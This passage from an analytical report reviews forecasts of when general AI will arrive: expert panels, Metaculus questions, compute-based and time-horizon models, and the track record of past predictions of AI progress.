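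The median expert gave an 80% chance that human-level AI would be developed. If it is, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

Summaries that give 2050 as the experts' date for AGI leave out the condition that agreement comes this century. If the chance of agreement this century is 80%, the chance by 2050 is roughly half that, or 40%. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. These figures imply that the experts wouldn't reach even odds until the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't give exactly what a typical panelist would have said.

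The LEAP panel gave a later date than the 2023 survey, even though it had seen two and a half more years of progress and its milestone is in most respects much easier than HLMI. LEAP's milestone leaves out physical work, tolerates some failures and allows a machine that costs more than a person. Part of the reason for the later date may be that most panelists would have to agree that a system met the definition. That could take years after a suitable system existed, especially since somebody would have to test it in every non-physical occupation. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than people who build AI.

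The definition is not entirely clear either. A footnote in the institute's report describes AGI as a system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. On the performance scale of Morris and colleagues, the report's other definition corresponds to Expert and the footnote's to something above Virtuoso. Panelists who had the footnote's version in mind would have good reason to give later dates.

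An earlier LEAP result shows how easily this kind of question leads to mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's first report gave the chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%, but panelists had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that rapid progress best described events. Someone certain that progress will be slow might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. A discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* credits a reader who writes as titotal with a large part in getting the wording corrected.

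According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in the LEAP experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if the experts settled their disagreements, a wide range of dates would remain. But nearly all the forecasts were far more conservative than AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent.

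### Metaculus and its two definitions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, which it combines into a continuously updated community prediction. It has had two questions about AGI since 2020, both decided by lists of specific tests.

The easier question concerns the first "weakly general" system. A single system has to do all of these things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person in conversation, of the type used for the silver Loebner Prize
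- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where only common sense settles what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The harder question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try to expose the machine. It must also average at least 90% on a large collection of exam questions, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. It also has to control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from instructions written for people.

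With fixed tests, nobody has to wait for a panel to agree. But the tests reflect what seemed hard in 2020, and none of them resembles a job. The harder question depends on robotics because it includes the model car, so AI could take over most office work, or most AI research, before Metaculus counted it as general. A system could also pass every test and still fail the everyday tasks that Epoch AI gave the models it tested.

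Grace and colleagues list a Metaculus median that moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, presumably for the harder question. They also list a 2023 median of 2043 from Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong records. Both 2023 medians were fairly close to the AI researchers' 2047 for HLMI. The 2025 Metaculus median is nearly twenty years earlier than the conditional date that LEAP's experts gave a year later. Some of that difference may come from self-selection, because Metaculus users choose which questions to answer and AGI questions probably attract people who expect AGI soon.

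### Forecasts that news has overtaken

Panels update more often than surveys of researchers, but even LEAP's eighth round closed before the most striking results of 2026. In LEAP's first year, its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, six months after the eighth round ended. METR's study of Anthropic came out in the same month as the proof. Lifland and colleagues responded by forecasting that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

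LEAP's experts may not change their forecasts nearly as much. Most of them changed their view of AI's importance only slightly between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, when models were also improving quickly. But the 2050 date they gave in May 2026 is no longer good evidence of what they would say in December. The 2022 survey similarly went out of date within months of closing.

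## How do quantitative models arrive at a date?

A quantitative model calculates a date from estimates of what general AI would require, how far developers are from that, and how fast they are closing the distance. This makes the reasoning visible, whereas surveys collect dates without showing how people reached them. When the evidence changes, the modeller can replace one number and rerun the calculation.

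### Compute needed and compute affordable

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors set the pattern for later models. It forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system using several comparisons with the human brain, called anchors, because nobody knew which was right. One anchor was the computation a brain does while a child grows up, and a far larger one was all the computation that went into evolving brains. Cotra then projected how much compute the largest projects could afford as chips got cheaper and budgets grew, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. The forecast date is the first year when those projects could afford enough compute.

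If the growth rates stay constant, the wait is:

years = log(N / A) / log(g · a)

N is the compute needed with today's algorithms, A is the compute a project can afford today, g is the yearly growth in affordable compute, and a is the yearly gain from algorithms. Suppose N is 100 million times A (the numbers here are round ones, not Cotra's). If affordable compute doubles every year and algorithms improve 1.3-fold, the wait is 19 years. If affordable compute grows fourfold every year and algorithms improve threefold, the wait is a little over seven years.

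To get a distribution of dates instead of a single year, the modeller assigns a probability to each possible value of N and calculates the corresponding date. Each factor of ten in N moves the date by 2.4 years in the slow example but only 11 months in the fast one, so faster growth makes the dates earlier and narrows their range.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which reviews earlier methods, gives the median in Cotra's report as 2050. Cotra moved it to about 2040 in 2022. Models by Tom Davidson and Epoch AI kept the brain-based requirement but also let AI gradually take over research tasks, which speeds up progress. Davidson's model first gave 2040. With the same method of setting the requirement but newer, faster growth rates for compute and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's model gives 2034 with its median inputs.

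### Extending the time horizon

The AI Futures Project based its forecast on a benchmark trend instead of the brain. For *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario, it estimated when METR's time horizon would be long enough for a "superhuman coder". A superhuman coder matches a company with 30 copies of each programmer, all as good as the company's best one and working 30 times as fast. This milestone is similar to the Automated Coder (AC) but somewhat more demanding.

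To get a date from the trend, a forecaster has to choose the horizon that the milestone requires and the shape of the curve. The project gave a lot of weight to a faster-than-exponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The pseudonymous critic titotal objected in 2025 that there was little evidence for this curve and that it practically guarantees an early date.

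The arithmetic supports the second point. Doubling times that shrink by 10% add up to ten times the first one, however many there are. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. This table shows how long it takes to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours):

| Horizon at the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
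|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| 1 second | 86 months | 39 months |

If AI models' time horizons double at a steady rate, starting with a horizon 1/900 as long delays the forecast date by almost four years. If the doublings accelerate, the delay is 11 months, so that forecast hardly depends on how capable today's models are.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a theoretical argument for the accelerating curve. If AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, the horizon must eventually become infinite, which steady doubling never achieves. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't establish when. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. A pair of straight lines did best for three of four measures, including the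 logarithm of METR's horizon. This looks more like a single change of pace than continuous acceleration. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, leaned towards the same reading in December 2025 and attributed the faster growth since 2024 to the expansion of reinforcement learning.

In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project said that some of titotal's points had been useful in building a replacement. The replacement, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, gave much later dates. With the median inputs of Eli Lifland, one of its authors, the old model projected a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. About two of the five years came from projecting that AI would speed up research less before that milestone. The old model had ignored the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and a bug made it overstate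 how much the AI systems of the next few years would speed up research. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, counting experiment compute as a separate input added another, and revised estimates of the time-horizon trend accounted for the rest.

The new model kept the accelerating curve as an adjustable input. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing this input alone could move the predicted date of the AC from 2028 to 2049. The paper's alternative model has 8 inputs instead of 33, so it is easier to understand but leaves more out.

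### Feeding automation back into progress

Extending a trend line assumes that what drives the trend won't change. But growth in compute may slow as companies run short of chips, energy or money. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that, unless AI speeds up its own development enough to compensate, a slowdown would delay one-month horizons at 80% reliability by seven years compared with extending the trend. The AI Futures Model is meant to include both the compute slowdown and AI's effect on its own development.

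In a simulated run, the current AI systems automate some share of coding tasks, and the model combines their work with that of human programmers. More coding labour lets the company run more experiments, within the limits of its experiment compute. The company's research taste determines how well it chooses experiments and how much it learns from them. These lessons make the software more efficient, but the gains shrink as ideas get harder to find. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, which determines how capable the next AI systems are and therefore how much more they can automate.

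The AC arrives when effective compute reaches a required level, which the first version derived from the time horizon. Research taste then becomes the main source of further acceleration, because a company with almost unlimited coding labour still has a limited number of chips for experiments. With Lifland's inputs in December 2025, improvements in taste alone were not enough to keep progress accelerating in the median run. After full automation, each doubling of the research speed-up took 20% longer than the last, although the doublings got faster in 38% of runs.

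These percentages come from Monte Carlo simulation. Each forecaster supplies a range of plausible values for each uncertain input. The computer picks a value from every range, runs the model to get a date, and repeats this many times. If 300 of 1,000 runs reach the AC before 2029, the model gives that event a 30% chance. The result is less empirical than it looks, because *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that only some of the inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

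The forecasters then adjust the output by hand. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo added a year to his own median, bringing it to 2030.

### Measuring the distance in uplift and revenue

Nobody knows what time horizon an AC needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. So in August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set the required level of effective compute.

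Their favourite was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity they extrapolate is the uplift minus 1. If it grows exponentially:

months until AC = d · log₂[(U_AC − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

U₀ is today's uplift, U_AC is the uplift that an AC would provide, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, 20 for an AC, and a doubling time of five months. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings or about 21 months, so the AC arrives in May 2028. The same formula shows how much each input matters:

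| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| AC requires an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Kokotajlo regarded 1.04, the low end of the results from METR's second trial with developers, as roughly the lowest plausible value. Even that value delays the AC by only two years, whereas the shape of the horizon curve can shift the date by 21 years.

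The doubling time is the weakest input. Surveys of Anthropic's staff gave an uplift of 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 for Mythos Preview seven months later, which implies a doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. They argue that employees who always exaggerate by the same proportion won't distort the doubling time. But the 1.25 is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 is a geometric mean from a different survey. Part of the increase could therefore come from differences in who answered and how Anthropic averaged the answers.

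The revenue method is based on a trend in which the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much such a company would be earning when it first had an AC, then use the trend to convert that revenue into a score on the index. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers.

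The three methods gave similar dates for the AC, which Lifland and colleagues found surprising and somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and all three use the same model to project effective compute. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the risk of unconscious bias. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had already seen the output of the simple uplift model.

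### How the medians moved

These are the forecasters' own medians, after adjusting the model's output. The milestone is the AC unless the table names another one.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) | – |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
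| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 |

The scenario's title causes some confusion about the first row. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's post on Astral Codex Ten, suggests reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

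*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives two main reasons for the shift in April 2026. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time for METR's horizon fell from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon that an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the 80% horizon grows exponentially from that model's 70 minutes, with a constant doubling time, the faster doubling brings the AC about a year and a half closer, and the lower requirement another six months. New measurements support the first change, but the second is a judgement about how long a horizon an AC needs.

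The August medians don't show how much the forecasters differed in their uncertainty. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an AC by April 2030, Brendan Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered the model's chance of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. From August onwards, the forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters had not assumed this consistently before, so the change may explain a small part of the movement in their forecasts.

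### Keeping the runs that matched

Less than three months after the August update, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

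Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its inputs but threw out every run that did not match the new estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was February 2027, and AI typically reached the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. They then added a second requirement, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the forecast later, because most of the matching runs had grown even more steeply between May and November.

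All the forecasters now expect a SAR in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of a SAR before 2029 at 50%. The forecasters put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35 to 65%. This figure deserves less confidence than the SAR forecast, because the AI Futures Model simulates AI research in detail but converts research ability into general ability very roughly.

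Filtering is a standard way to update a model, but a hard filter treats the new estimate as exact. Suppose a true speed-up of at least 1.7 would make METR ten times as likely to publish such findings as a smaller one would. A 4% chance that the speed-up is that large would then rise to about 29%. For the chance to reach 50%, the findings would have to be 24 times as likely. This calculation is too cautious if the August model was badly wrong to begin with, as its developers concluded. They looked for the mistake in the inputs and the structure but reached no firm conclusion about what it was.

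The filtered forecast of February 2027 relies on the small fraction of runs that match the November observation. Those runs combine several unusually aggressive inputs, which also speed up everything after November. If AI sped up Anthropic's research for a reason the model leaves out, the runs match November's speed for the wrong reasons, and the forecast could be far too early or far too late.

### Extending simpler trends

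Lifland and colleagues did not rely on the filtered model alone. They also extended several trends without simulating the whole research process:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation | Late 2027 |
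| Each ECI point keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model of an intelligence explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, matching runs only | February 2027 |

The first method matters most for the argument about self-improvement, because it assumes no further acceleration. If AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate, it reaches the level of the best human researchers during 2027. The later of the method's two dates allows for uncertainty in the inputs. Some outside evidence suggests that AI's research taste is already fairly high. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research problems with checkable answers. These results leave open how well the model can choose which problems are worth working on.

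The two dates for uplift per ECI point depend on how much AI was helping a year ago. If it was hardly helping, the whole gain happened within twelve months, and extrapolating it gives July. If the staff's own reports are right, some of the gain came earlier, so growth has been slower and extrapolating it gives December. Davidson's model applies only if software alone can produce an intelligence explosion, which he considers uncertain. Cotra reached a similar result with a simpler method, and noted that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

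Most of these methods draw on data from Anthropic, so they could all be wrong together. It is reasonable to look at the leading company, since the milestone is the first SAR anywhere, but no other company's data can correct a mistake in Anthropic's. Under some of METR's alternative assumptions, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the AI Futures Project recognises that a published curve supports the near-doubling of the pace, while the 80% share and the speed-up of 1.7 rest on much less public evidence.

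Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He asks why the forecasters were so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's capability graph, when the company had been describing the acceleration for months. A small change in the estimated rate of an accelerating process changes the predicted date a lot, so a forecast that follows each new measurement will swing more than the evidence justifies. Without a slowdown, Mowshowitz would still be surprised if there were nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

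Outside checks on these models are also rare. Sarma and colleagues found that compute-based forecasts of AGI lack independent validation and that too few have reached their predicted dates to show how well calibrated they are. They recommend that institutions independent of the companies whose progress the models predict test them adversarially, as is done with climate and economic models. titotal's critique was an unpaid version of this testing, and the model that replaced the one titotal examined predicted a superhuman coder about five years later than its predecessor had.

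## How accurate have past forecasts of AI progress been?

Very few forecasts of general AI can be checked yet, because most are for the 2030s or later. But people have also predicted exam scores, game results, company revenues and the fate of particular jobs, and many of those predictions can now be checked. Forecasters have mostly underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics and on benchmarks, but have more often overestimated it for robots, driverless cars and the automation of whole occupations.

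### Go, exams and unsolved problems

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed that a machine would need "maybe ten years" to beat a top professional without a head start. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* also gives at least a decade as the usual expectation. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol five months later. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, had made a similar forecast in 2007 and was nearly right. Coulom's forecast was worse despite seven more years of evidence, probably because Go programs in early 2014 didn't yet use the deep neural networks that made AlphaGo strong.

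The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers allows a broader check, because it asked when each of 32 narrow tasks would become feasible. Levermore (2023) went through the list in February 2023 and judged that the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks by then, and that ten had happened. These are some of the hits and misses:

| Task | Median date given in 2016 | Done by February 2023? |
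|---|---|---|
| Write good Python code | 2026 | Yes |
| Transcribe speech as well as people | 2026 | Yes |
| Answer open-ended questions well | 2026 | Yes |
| Win at *Angry Birds* | 2020 | No |
| Win at *StarCraft* | 2021 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as people | Around the start of 2022 | No |

Levermore gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the probability forecast for each event and its outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the researchers' predicted dates had been 1.5 times as far away, they would have scored 0.27, and if the dates had been 1.5 times as close, 0.29, so they had the overall speed of progress about right.

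The researchers were much less good at predicting which tasks AI would achieve. Giving each of the 32 tasks a 28% chance, for an expected total of about nine successes, would have scored 0.216. Levermore's method rounds the researchers' probabilities down, which makes their forecasts look a little worse than they were, but they can't have beaten that flat guess by much. AI had moved faster than they expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

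The survey's mathematics forecast has been its least accurate so far. The median researcher expected AI to need 50 years to come up with and prove theorems fit for top journals. OpenAI's results of October 2026 met the proving part of that description about forty years early, but people supplied the problems.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, with questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that participants had given to what AI went on to achieve by mid-2025:

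| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters' scepticism helped them more on other topics. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and climate experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and the individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

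The most striking miss concerns famous open problems in mathematics. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected AI to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in 27 years, or around 2050. Todd gives the median in AI Impacts' 2024 survey as about 2054. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that the solution took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars of computing. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

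The LEAP experts' median of 60% by 2040 was a better forecast, but they disagreed widely. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave about 81% or more and another quarter gave about 30% or less.

### LEAP's near-term forecasts

LEAP's members had seen much better models than the 2022 forecasters had, but they still underestimated progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the experts expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. It had reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems, Todd predicted a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public. The best model had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

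By the spring of 2026, superforecasters' predictions had caught up with those of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups and the public to predict the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The best at the time of the survey was an hour and a half. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's forecast with more than seven months left in the year and was within half an hour of the other two.

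The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. Even if the horizon went back to doubling every seven months, its average pace from 2019 to 2025, that would take only about ten months, until early 2027. So all three groups seem to have expected a sharp slowdown, or to have given the existing trend little weight.

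### Radiologists, cars and company leaders

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website that tracks well-known predictions, marks this forecast as missed. Hinton drew a conclusion about an occupation from a claim about one of its tasks, reading scans. Software can be very good at spotting a tumour but unable to discuss it with the surgeon or take responsibility for the diagnosis.

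Driverless cars have a longer list of missed dates. Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Neither happened. Waymo did open a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Making a car that could drive itself within a limited area was evidently much easier than making one that could drive itself anywhere.

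The Ledger also marks three predictions by company leaders for 2025 as missed. Musk had said that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of that year, which was plainly wrong. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change what companies produce. His prediction is harder to judge, because coding agents were selling well by the autumn of 2025 and the word "may" makes it difficult to prove wrong.

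The third was from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Anthropic, which is not a typical employer of programmers, passed that level in its own code in September 2026, 18 months later. Todd thinks company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that whatever they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Amodei's claim just about fits that rule for Anthropic's own code, but not for code in general.

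Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 statement that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. AI has come close to this level in mathematics, but for the prediction to come true, it would have to reach it in biology and engineering too, within months. In November, the best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

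### How AI 2027 has done

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it makes many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how far each quantity had moved with how far the scenario predicted it would move by then. A result of 1 means progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. In February 2026 the aggregate was about 0.65. A preliminary count using data up to July raised it to about 0.75, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 0.7 to 0.9.

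The average covers very different results:

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

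The SWE-bench score started at 72% and had risen by 2.5 of the predicted 13 percentage points, or about a fifth. The grade for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which forecast it is compared with. The horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace in a graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a central trajectory from the model behind the graph, it was growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace.

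Lifland and Kokotajlo were assessing their own forecasts, and few outsiders have repeated the exercise in detail. *Checking in on AI-2027* found in the autumn of 2025 that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September, and described the scenario as one month ahead of reality. The scenario had come out in April, so events took six months to cover five months of predictions. That is about 0.83 times the predicted pace, which isn't far from Lifland and Kokotajlo's own later figures.

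In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 0.75 times, between about August 2027 and late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which gave them mid-2028 to mid-2030. Some shortfall was to be expected in any case, because the authors' median forecasts were later than 2027.

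The scenario's ending depends most on how much AI speeds up AI research. In February, that speed-up was one of the quantities running behind the scenario. The authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so the speed-up at the end of the year looked roughly like the scenario's starting point. Nine months later, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution surely grew in between, but much of the change must come from better information about something nobody had measured well.

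### What people get wrong, and in which direction

People who follow AI closely can predict benchmark scores fairly well a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a survey of 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter and posts about AI. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their forecasts were for the end of 2025:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
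|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

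Both this group and *AI 2027* overestimated SWE-bench scores, so enthusiasts can overshoot on benchmarks too. The group's more serious error was underestimating revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure was a few months old. But many respondents wrote that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, whereas actual revenue grew 4.8-fold.

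Other forecasts since then have also been too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that it had already reached $100 billion by July. Most LEAP panelists expected 4% of work tasks to be AI-assisted by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. Hinton and the company leaders went wrong by predicting changes to entire jobs. AI revenue can grow quickly while job losses remain slow, because a company can pay for a lot of help with parts of a job and still need a person to do the rest.

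Forecasters have been most consistently too optimistic about physical tasks. The 2016 researchers thought laundry folding was five or six years away, but in late 2026 the best language models still couldn't get laundry into a simulated washing machine. That record may be a poor guide to the next few years, though, because robots have recently improved fast at precision tasks. A forecaster who pushes back every robotics date on principle could predict too late, as the mathematicians did.

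### Why the record looks slower than it may be

Todd's October 2026 review is the broadest recent comparison, and it includes Todd's own forecasts. Its finding that nearly everyone underestimated progress suits Todd's March 2025 argument that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But Todd also discloses some bad misses. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by December 2027, and forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which models passed a year early. Of Todd's five formal forecasts on the LEAP panel, three were within the stated interval and two were much too slow.

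Todd blames two habits for the errors. The first was assuming a pace halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, when the faster trend continued. The second was treating every percentage point on a benchmark as an equal amount of progress. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who counts the first gain as two points will expect the same progress to raise a score of 10% only to 12%, which is too low.

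Famous predictions are a worse sample than Todd's. People remember Hinton's remark because it was confident and wrong. They'll remember Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, for predicting in July 2025 that AI would soon make this kind of progress in mathematics, a prediction the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Nobody keeps a list of the dull predictions that were about right. The Ledger says it logs the loudest predictions, so its score of one success in five is weak evidence of how well company leaders forecast in general.

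Tournaments and panels avoid this by fixing the questions in advance, but early counts of their results are still biased toward underestimates of progress. If experts predict 75% on a benchmark by 2030, an underestimate is clear as soon as a model reaches that score, perhaps in 2026, but an overestimate can't be confirmed until 2030. LEAP's results so far therefore overstate how often its members underestimated progress. Levermore judged all 32 tasks at the same time, which reduces this problem, and found hardly any bias in either direction. However, that check took place just before GPT-4 came out, so it doesn't cover the years in which most of the large misses occurred.

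### Does a good year's forecasting help with AGI dates?

How well people predicted AI progress in 2025 offers little guidance on whose forecasts of general AI to trust. Epoch AI compared survey respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The group expecting it by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores, but the other group was slightly more accurate, by a margin that could easily be chance.

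This makes sense if the two groups disagree about what benchmarks mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades, which Epoch AI contrasts with Eli Lifland's much shorter ones. Someone can expect models to score highly on every benchmark and still think most of the work of building general AI lies elsewhere, so benchmark results won't settle the disagreement.

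The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion, but less strongly than it first appears to. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. However, those estimates were about catastrophes, not AGI dates, and most of the short-run questions weren't about AI.

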